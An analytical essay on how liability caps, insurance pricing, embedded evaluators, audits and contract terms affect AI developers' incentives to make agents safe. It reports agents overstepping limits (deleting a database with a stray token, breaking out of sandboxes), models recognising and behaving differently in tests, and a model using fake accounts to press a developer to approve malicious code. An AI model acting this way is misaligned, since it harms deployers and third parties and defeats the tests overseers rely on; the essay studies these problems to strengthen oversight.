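One of Cowbell's own examples involves an agent that pays a company's bills. It misreads which orders the company has approved and pays for some that the company had canceled. A supplier then goes into liquidation, so the company cannot get all its money back. Suppose that the unrecoverable amount is $120,000, the policy has a $10,000 retention, and the company pays the agent's vendor $500 a month under a contract with a 12-month cap. (These figures are invented.)

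1. The company bears the first $10,000 and Cowbell pays the other $110,000.
2. The payment gives Cowbell the right of subrogation, so it can pursue the company's claim against the vendor.
3. Cowbell gets the claim with all its weaknesses. The vendor can rely on the same disclaimers and cap that it could have used against its customer, so it owes at most $6,000.
4. Cowbell compares $6,000 with the cost of a lawyer and drops the matter.
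5. The vendor pays nothing.

Without insurance, the company would also have recovered at most $6,000 from the vendor. But it would have lost at least $114,000 and might have canceled its subscription and warned others. With insurance, it lost only $10,000 and may keep the agent. Insurance can therefore weaken pressure from customers as well as leave the vendor with no legal bill.

Cowbell could also sue the company that trained the model. That company may have no contract with the deployer, and so no liability cap to rely on. But the claim might well fail because the loss was purely financial.

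An insurer has more reason to sue the developer if the same fault affects many policyholders. A thousand customers with $6,000 claims would give it $6 million to pursue, and it would need to prove the fault only once. It could also compare the claim files for signs that the developer had ignored repeated warnings. Such evidence could matter under a contract like OpenAI's, where the liability cap does not apply to gross negligence. An insurer with many customers is therefore a more serious threat to a careless developer than any one small deployer. Arbitration clauses might still force it to bring the claims one at a time.

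### Policies that developers buy

Trout describes three kinds of insurance that developers already buy and that may cover AI. Technology errors and omissions insurance pays when, for example, a customer sues over a bug that an agent wrote. General liability insurance pays for injuries and property damage. Some cyber policies may pay if a developer's agent makes a data breach worse.

If a developer's liability to each customer is capped at 12 months' fees, its own insurance against those customers' claims covers an amount that is already small. The insurance matters more for claims outside the cap, such as copyright indemnities and harm to third parties. An insurer that covers those claims has a direct reason to examine the developer's work, whereas a deployer's insurer has to rely on what the deployer knows or on its own tests.

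Developers have little insurance for disasters. Trout thinks their policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The limits on each claim would also be far too low. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of losses from an AI catastrophe, at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 8%, a policy with a $300 million limit would cost $24 million a year. Trout expects few insurers to sell cover beyond about $500 million.

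The largest companies can avoid these prices by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. This may save money and simplify claims, but it does little for safety, because the parent still bears the loss and no outsider with money at stake checks its judgment about the risk.

### Pricing an agent from its test results

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this record goes out of date too quickly for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They propose using tests of the current system instead. Insurers would use ordinary performance tests to estimate how often an agent fails, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave, to see how bad a failure could get.

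Their formula multiplies the average cost of a failure by the probability of failure per task and the number of tasks to get the expected loss. It then adjusts for the agent's design, the industry and the risk that many customers will have losses at the same time, and adds the insurer's profit margin.

Suppose an agent processes 100,000 refunds a year, tests find one serious error per 50,000 refunds, and an error costs $5,000 on average. The expected annual loss is $10,000. The insurer takes off 20% because the agent needs approval for large refunds, adds 50% for a risky industry, and then adds 25% for losses that might occur together, which gives $15,000. If profit is 20% of the premium, the premium is $18,750.

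If the vendor halves the agent's error rate, the premium falls to $9,375. The deployer would then pay the vendor up to $9,375 more for the improvement, even though it could not have measured the difference itself. A good insurer can therefore help a safer developer charge more.

In the economic model's example of a $10 million failure, suppose the developer's liability is capped at $1 million and the deployer or its insurer always collects that amount in full. The developer's incentive to make the agent safe then depends heavily on how the insurer sets the deployer's premium.

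| Deployer's insurance | Developer acts as if it bore | Safety spending | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the deployer sees half the difference in safety between agents | $5.5 million | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Full cover at the same price for every agent | $1 million | $0 | 10% |
| Full cover at a price that reflects 80% of the difference | $8.2 million | $282,000 | 2.4% |

Insurance bought by a deployer can thus make the developer more or less careful than it would be without that insurance. Cowbell's published factors seem closer to the middle row in how they treat the developer's own work, although its underwriters also use other information.

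Some evidence suggests that developers differ enough for such pricing to be worthwhile. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, the results varied widely, even though the models were similar in ability and age. Trout and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' safeguards. Insurers in other fields already reward precautions, with discounts of up to 25% for cyber customers and premiums that differ by up to about 40% between nuclear plants. But a premium based on tests is accurate only if the tests are, and an agent may behave differently during testing.

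The proposal's lead author, Trout, also has a commercial interest in it, as an employee of a company that sells insurance for AI agents and maintains a standard for certifying them. The report discloses this and states that its other authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. This worries insurers because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at the same time.

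Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive a bad year.

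Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, at least for now. They give some reasons why such failures might be less widespread than the market shares suggest. Each provider sells several kinds of model, and many vendors can switch to another provider in an emergency. Providers also fix faults quickly. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering and withdrew it within about a week.

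This exclusion does not change what a provider legally owes anyone. Its effect on the provider's incentives depends on the insurance it replaces. If deployers would otherwise have had full cover at the same price for every model, the exclusion strengthens those incentives, because deployers again have a reason to care which model they use. In the table, the developer moves from the second row to the first. The exclusion weakens the incentives if insurers would have priced each model by its test results, because insurers that never pay for a model's failures have little reason to test models, charge more for the worse ones or sue the companies that trained them.

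The worst outcome comes when a deployer buys a policy and does not notice the exclusion. It then chooses an agent as if the insurer would cover a loss that it will bear itself. A developer whose customers all made that mistake would face the incentives in the second row, with nothing to gain from safety spending. This seems a realistic danger for small businesses, which may assume that a policy sold for AI agents covers the most obvious way for an agent to go wrong.

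The exclusion would also be hard to apply. After the PocketOS deletion, an insurer could have blamed Claude for choosing to delete the volume. PocketOS could have blamed the token it had left in a file, or Cursor for failing to block the command. To collect on its policy, PocketOS would have had reason to argue that the model was not at fault, but in a claim against Anthropic it would have needed to argue the opposite.

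Trout and colleagues recognize that insurers often cannot establish the cause of a loss without detailed records of what the agent did. An investigator might have to run the same instructions on the model without the vendor's software, then check the vendor's own training data and the pressure its instructions put on the model. Few claims would be large enough to justify that expense. But an insurer that investigated would learn a lot about how models fail, and could use that knowledge to decide which models to cover once it dropped the exclusion.

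They also want model providers to give insurers data about their customers, such as whether safety filters are on and how often an agent takes high-impact actions. This data would make cover cheaper and help insurers reward careful deployers. But insurers would learn more from it about how customers use a model than about how well the provider trained it. An insurer that depended on three companies for its data might also hesitate to sue any of them.

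### Where insurers could improve care at the largest developers

Trout (2025) is less hopeful that insurers can reduce the ordinary losses of a leading AI company's customers. Chatbots that invent facts, for instance, put off banks and other customers that need reliable answers. The company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so developers already spend heavily on solving it. Insurance would add little to that incentive and might weaken it.

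This argument is stronger for failures that customers see every day than for rare ones. A deployer will soon notice that an agent gets refunds wrong, but may use one for years before discovering that it deletes databases. Trout acknowledges that businesses struggle to evaluate AI systems and thinks insurers could help by vouching for the safer ones. The later report relies on the same idea, but it is mainly about agent vendors and deployers rather than the companies that train the models.

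Trout sees much more scope for insurers to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties. A developer gains few customers by reducing the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it pays for basic safety research, its competitors can use the results for free. A disaster at one company could also turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each company bears only part of the damage its carelessness might do to the industry. Founders of young companies may also be overconfident.

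The evidence that developers neglect these risks is weaker than the theoretical argument that they would. Trout cites news reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, about 70% thought safety research should be prioritized more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased decisions, which Trout reads as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending.

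Trout's preferred model comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and an institute to inspect one another's plants. The insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the inspection results in setting its premiums. AI developers could do something similar, and Trout would make the insurance compulsory because developers are unlikely to organize it voluntarily.

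The nuclear operators already had liability insurance when the accident happened, and it did not prevent the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at solving an industry's shared problems, but nobody can observe how many accidents either kind prevented. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company against its industry's usual practice, so a single insurer for the whole industry could limit its payouts by keeping that standard low. Trout thinks strict liability would avoid this problem.

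### Which developers could pay a $20 billion claim

Many arguments for insuring AI developers assume the developers could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. Trout tested this with a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, could clearly have paid. Trout thought such a claim could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups, including Anthropic, although Anthropic had the best chance among the smaller ones of raising more money. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, probably lacked the cash but might have persuaded investors to provide it.

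Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, so the $20 billion claim would have equaled a third of the company's value. That judgment is now out of date. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The claim would be about 1.1% of that value. Market value is not cash, and it would fall after a disaster. But even if Anthropic lost nine-tenths of its value, it would be worth about $175 billion and could probably raise the money.

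Anthropic's new wealth gives it more to lose from harming third parties, whose claims its customer contracts cannot cap. That wealth also weakens the argument that the company needs insurance because it is judgment-proof. Any case for insurance then has to rest on the other problems Trout identifies, such as competition and overconfidence. Trout had already concluded that these problems mattered more than a shortage of assets, and doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

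Smaller developers could still be judgment-proof. The French model provider Mistral was worth about $6 billion in 2025, and many agent vendors are worth far less.

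## What outsiders can observe of a developer's safety work

An insurer can reward a developer for a safer agent only if it can tell that the agent is safer. Customers face the same problem when they decide what to pay. A warranty that the developer tested its agent properly is worth little if nobody can check. Rewarding the safety work that shows up in test results can also draw effort away from the work that does not.

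### Paying for what tests measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem for employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when a job includes important work that nobody can measure, a fixed salary may be better than a bonus for the measurable part.

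Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Some reduce routine errors, such as wrong refunds, which tests measure well. The others work on rare, severe failures, such as deleted databases, which tests seldom reveal. On either task, n researchers prevent $1 million × √n of customers' losses a year, so each additional person prevents less than the one before. The developer moves people between the tasks until one more person would save the developer the same amount on either.

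| Developer's share of routine losses | Developer's share of rare losses | Researchers on routine errors | Researchers on rare failures | Total losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 5 | $4.47 million |
| 30% | 10% | 9 | 1 | $4 million |
| 30% | 30% | 5 | 5 | $4.47 million |

The developer starts in the first row. Insurers then begin to set deployers' premiums from test results. Customers will therefore pay more for an agent that makes fewer routine errors, and the developer acts as if it bore 30% of the losses from those errors. It moves four researchers off work on rare failures. Its test scores improve, but its customers lose about $470,000 more a year.

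This result depends on a fixed team size. If the developer could hire as many researchers as it liked at the same salary, it would leave five people on rare failures and hire others for routine errors. In practice, experienced researchers, computing power and time before a release are scarce, so the two tasks probably compete to some extent. Some work also helps with both. A model that follows instructions more reliably should make fewer refund errors and break fewer rules against deleting things.

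Liability does not have this bias, because a developer that is liable for a deleted database must pay whether or not any test predicted the deletion. But a cap based on fees removes most of the developer's liability for very large losses, which are often the losses that tests predict worst.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Tests measure routine reliability well. In 1,000 trials, an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong will make about 50 mistakes, and one that gets 1% wrong will make about 10. An insurer can easily tell them apart and charge accordingly.

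Rare failures are much harder to measure. If an agent completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a year would fail about 300 times a year.

Suppose one developer's agent causes a $1 million loss once in every 100,000 tasks and a rival's does so once in every million. A deployer with 100,000 tasks a year would lose an average of $1 million a year with the first agent and $100,000 with the second. Yet in a test of 1,000 trials, the first agent has a 99% chance of passing every trial and the second has a 99.9% chance. An insurer that relied on this test would almost certainly charge the same for both, so the safer developer would get no benefit from its extra work.

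An insurer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Automated testing may make that affordable, but the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real work. An insurer could run 300,000 variations on a refund request and learn little about what the agent does when it finds a stray password, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS.

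Red teaming finds failures faster because the testers deliberately create the dangerous situation. Suppose they show an agent a stray password 100 times and it misuses the password 20 times. The insurer still needs to know how often agents come across stray passwords in their work. If the agent finds one in every 1,000 tasks, it will misuse one once in 5,000 tasks, but if it finds one in every million tasks, it will do so only once in 5 million.

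Trout and colleagues, who recommend basing insurance prices on test scores, accept that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. They think this is making the worst incidents more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If they are right, a growing share of an insurer's expected losses will come from failures that small tests are unlikely to find.

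### Models that recognize a test

A larger test does not help if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

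A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure does not show how inaccurate test results are. Anthropic has tried to get closer to an answer by using tools that examine a model's internal states to find audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence one of the model's decisions. These made up 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An insurer would need that estimate to correct a test score.

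Anthropic's November 2026 risk assessment illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, and checked whether it used credentials or files from outside, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. But it also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

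A fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Suppose a model misuses credentials 10% of the time when it treats a situation as real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1%. If the next version recognizes 99% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, although the rate in real use is still 10%. An insurer that based its prices on these scores would cut the premium by 90% even though the risk had not changed.

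Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks, which the developer might not have intended. Even experts who examine the same models disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

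Awareness of a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it does something harmful only because it believes no real person will be harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that possibility after the AISI incident. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers, and recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

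Insurers have good reason to give bad test results more weight than good ones. If a model misuses a password in a test, the insurer knows it can do so, which justifies a higher premium. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, so it should earn only a small discount for severe risks, though a larger one for routine reliability.

Records from real use avoid some of these problems. If an insurer had 1,000 customers each running 100,000 tasks a year on the same agent, its records would cover 100 million tasks a year, and a one-in-a-million failure would appear about 100 times. But by then customers would already have suffered about 100 losses, and the developer might have replaced the model. These records help an insurer charge for failures that have already begun to happen, but much of the most valuable safety work prevents failures that nobody has seen yet.

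### Assessors inside the developers

An assessor who works inside a developer can look at the safety work itself. A list of the team's projects, for example, could show that only one researcher in ten was working on rare failures, which test scores would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, has an interest in that conclusion because it now does embedded evaluation.

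In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

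Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

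Even so, METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI was making its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of that version's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An insurer with only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was.

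OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. They cover narrower questions, and the terms differ.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, with redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
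| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and their unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests and records of past tests | One report, on released models only, with possible redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Saved versions, test records and misbehavior records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

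Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not keep this promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access, because OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

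Two of the publishing limits matter for safety spending. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee might be the only person who can say that a team rushed a test to meet a release date. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an unreleased model could also harm third parties. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but insurers and customers will not see them.

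### Whether insurers can use the findings

Anyone can read a published assessment, but an insurer would struggle to use one to set a premium. METR's work at Anthropic has so far focused on catastrophic risks, and a developer could have a low risk of catastrophe and still sell an agent that deletes a database once in every 10,000 tasks. The OpenAI assessments are closer to what a deployer's insurer needs, because they look for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. But they mostly concern training and internal use, so an insurer would still have to estimate how often the same behavior would cause a deployer a loss.

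The assessments are also hard to compare, since each covers different questions under different terms. In the economic model, developers can charge more for being safer only when customers can tell one developer's risk from another's. A report that finds serious gaps in one company's monitoring doesn't let customers make that comparison if nobody has examined its rivals in the same way. Customers might even punish the company that allowed the closer inspection.

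GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. That would suit insurers, because a one-off check soon goes out of date. The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks and the Apollo pilot four months, so a developer could behave unusually well while the assessors are there. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

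Assessors also depend on the developer's cooperation. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers provide access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence against this view, but does not show what METR would do if a finding threatened its access, or how Anthropic would respond to one that threatened its sales.

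Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which could make its findings more relevant to deployers' losses. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay for them.

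### Certificates and outside auditors

A certificate is easier for an insurer to use than a long report. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, maintains a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. An auditor checks an agent against the standard's requirements, and a company whose agent passes can show the result to customers and insurers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use such audit reports to speed up their assessments, and perhaps refuse to cover agents that do not meet a suitable standard. They compare this approach to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

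The comparison is closest for precautions that an auditor can verify directly, such as an approval step before a deletion, and weaker for the quality of a model's training. If certificates affect sales, they will also create the multitask problem, in which a vendor has more reason to work on the requirements the standard lists than on anything it leaves out.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sells insurance, so unlike a certifier that only collects fees, it could lose money if dangerous agents meet its standard. But a strict standard would leave it with fewer customers to insure.

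Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The deadline may change little at OpenAI, which, according to Mowshowitz, presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

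The companies do not appear to have promised to publish the auditors' findings or share them with insurers. A developer's own insurer could ask for the full audit before selling a policy. A deployer's insurer usually has no contract with the developer, so it would have to rely on whatever becomes public. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before those standards are set.

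## Contract and policy terms that keep the incentive to invest

A developer that pays part of each loss has a reason to prevent losses even if no auditor, insurer or customer can judge its safety work. Contracts and insurance policies can make the developer pay this share in several ways, though each has a drawback and most have loopholes. They can also require particular precautions, which works better than making the developer pay a share when it could not afford to pay for an accident.

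### An uninsured retention

Suppose the developer in the example of a $10 million failure is liable for the whole loss and buys insurance for everything above a $3 million retention. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, only the retention affects how much it spends on safety. It spends about $81,000, and the probability of a failure is 6.7%.

If the premium also reflects half of any change in the expected insured loss, the developer acts as if it bore $6.5 million of the loss (the $3 million retention plus half of the insured $7 million). It spends about $236,000, and the probability falls to about 3.1%. The total expected cost is $543,000, close to the minimum of $522,000.

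A suitable clause might read: "The developer will pay the first $3 million of each loss and will not insure that amount or recover it from the customer." Without the restrictions on insurance and recovery, the developer could buy a second policy to cover the $3 million or use an indemnity to pass it to the customer. The clause is expensive for a young company, which has to keep $3 million available. A developer with only $1 million would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, and in the model it would spend nothing on safety.

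Like a cap, a fixed retention does not reward the developer for limiting a loss that has passed $3 million. Coinsurance does, because the developer pays a percentage of every loss. If the developer pays 30%, reducing a loss from $10 million to $4 million saves it $1.8 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests coinsurance for claims about a model's output, which insurers can only partly verify.

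### A higher cap for harm caused by agents

Some negotiated contracts contain a "super cap", a higher liability limit for particular kinds of harm. National Law Review describes it as a multiple of the general cap and a compromise between an ordinary cap and unlimited liability. For agents, the clause might read: "If the agent exceeds its authority, the developer's liability is limited to five times the fees paid in the previous 12 months."

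For the retailer paying $200,000 a year, this raises the cap to $1 million. That is below the $2 million threshold, so a developer with one such customer still spends nothing. With 100 such customers, the developer's spending rises from $460,000 to $782,000, and each customer's chance of a failure falls from 1% to 0.2%. The extra spending is about $3,200 per customer, or 1.6% of the fee, and it reduces each customer's expected uncovered loss by $80,000. The developer's expected payouts stay the same because each payout is five times as large but a fifth as likely.

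The main drawback is the risk of many claims at once. If a flaw in the shared model affects all 100 customers, the developer owes $100 million instead of $20 million. The law firm Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output* warns start-ups that a broad, uncapped indemnity can make them harder to insure, raise questions in their next financing round and lead later customers to expect the same.

Choosing the multiple is also difficult. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), which covers contracts with the firms that install agents, says that neither side can model the risk well.

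A developer can agree to a high liability cap but avoid most of that liability in other ways. If the contract excludes lost profits, raising the cap doesn't help a retailer whose loss is nearly all lost profit. The developer might also sign through a subsidiary with too few assets to pay up to the cap.

### No cap for gross negligence or hidden faults

Under a contract like OpenAI's, the cap does not apply if the developer was grossly negligent. Suppose the cap is $200,000 and a court would treat spending less than $100,000 on testing as gross negligence. A developer that spends nothing has a 10% chance of owing $10 million, so its expected cost is $1 million. If it spends $100,000, it has a 6.1% chance of owing $200,000, and its total expected cost falls to about $112,000. It will do the required testing but no more, even though the efficient amount is $322,000.

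This exception costs a careful developer little beyond the expense of defending against weak claims. But a customer has to prove what happened inside the developer's company. In this example, if customers could prove this in fewer than about 9% of cases, the developer would skip the testing.

The contract may also reimpose a limit on the liability that the exception uncaps. A sample clause on the website AI Standard of Care removes the cap for gross negligence in one paragraph, then sets a super cap that applies despite the exception.

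For concealed defects, a contract could say: "The cap does not apply if the developer knew of the fault and did not tell the customer." Like the fraud exception in company sales, this term discourages lying but gives the developer a reason not to look for faults. Adding "or would have found it by running the tests in Schedule A" removes much of that reason, provided the schedule contains the right tests.

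### Fees that depend on results

A customer can hold back part of the fee until the agent has worked properly for a set period. Suppose the retailer puts 20% of its $200,000 fee in escrow for a year and gets that money back if there is a serious failure. The developer then has another $40,000 at stake. This is too little to change how the developer handles the risk of a $10 million failure, but the retailer can collect it without having to find the developer's assets.

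A bond can give a vendor more to lose. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes a certification system for agents, suggests that providers of high-risk agents might first have to post a bond or carry insurance. A $3 million bond would be a substantial stake, but if its capital costs 8% a year, the bond would cost $240,000 a year, more than the retailer's entire fee.

A contract can also let customers pay less when an agent performs badly. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must process 99% of invoices correctly, with a credit against the fee if it does not. The insurance broker EPIC (2026) advises customers to negotiate measurable accuracy targets, because a promise of zero errors is probably unrealistic. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, reports that more deals now include accuracy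 thresholds and duties to fix poor results, although vendors resist some of the terms customers want.

These targets suit frequent, small errors. A 99% target allows 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 invoices, and a $10 mistake counts the same as a $10 million one. A vendor may also insist that fee credits are the customer's only remedy. The customer could then recover less than if the contract had made no promise about accuracy.

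A contract that rewards the wrong result can make an agent more dangerous. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, the firm installing the agent earns $50 a month for every second it cuts from a process. The firm could earn that bonus by removing an approval step.

### Guarantees and insured agents already on sale

Some vendors already stand to lose money if their agents perform poorly. Intercom charges for each conversation that its customer service agent, Fin, resolves. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom representative said, "We now carry a lot of the risk", because poor performance reduces the company's revenue. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) adds a refund for dissatisfied new customers, and its *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers to pay large customers if Fin resolves too few conversations. Richpanel, which also sells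 support agents, makes a similar promise in *Trust · Guarantee*.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, has insurance that covers what its agents do. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describes a plan to protect cardholders whose agents buy the wrong thing.

| Offer | When it pays | What it pays | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom, refund | The customer is dissatisfied in the first 90 days | Fees for Fin, up to $1 million | At least 250 paid conversations; Intercom can withdraw the offer at any time |
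| Intercom, performance | Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations | $1 million | More than 250,000 conversations a month; customers must apply |
| Richpanel | The resolution rate falls below the promised level | A refund | Excludes outside outages, tasks beyond the agreed scope and periods when the customer told the agent to escalate |
| ElevenLabs | For example, an agent gives a customer incorrect information | Insurance, with no published limit or retention | Certification under the AIUC-1 standard |
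| American Express (planned) | A registered agent departs from the purchase the cardholder approved | The purchase price and other reasonable charges | US cards; the cardholder must first try to return the item; vague requests such as "best" may not qualify |

The support-agent guarantees depend on how many conversations the agent resolves, so they give developers little reason to prevent rare but costly answers. Fin could invent a refund policy in 10,000 conversations and still resolve more than 65% of a large customer's total. Intercom says Fin resolves 76% on average, and the company can probably also turn away applicants whose questions look unusually difficult.

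ElevenLabs' insurance is closer to cover for actual harm. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories for the certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Fortune (2025), that company's prices reflect how safe an agent is, which would reward ElevenLabs for improving its test results. But without a published limit or retention, outsiders cannot tell how much of a large loss ElevenLabs would bear.

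A vendor can also insure its guarantee. Armilla's *AI Insurance* offers start-ups a policy that pays the customer when an agent misses a contractual target, so the vendor can make the promise "without self-insuring it". If the policy covered the full amount for a flat premium, the vendor would lose nothing by missing the target. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* presents the insurance as a credible signal of quality, which is plausible if the insurer tests the product first. The insurer's test would then provide the signal, but the vendor's incentive to meet the target would still depend on the premium and on any part of the loss it pays itself.

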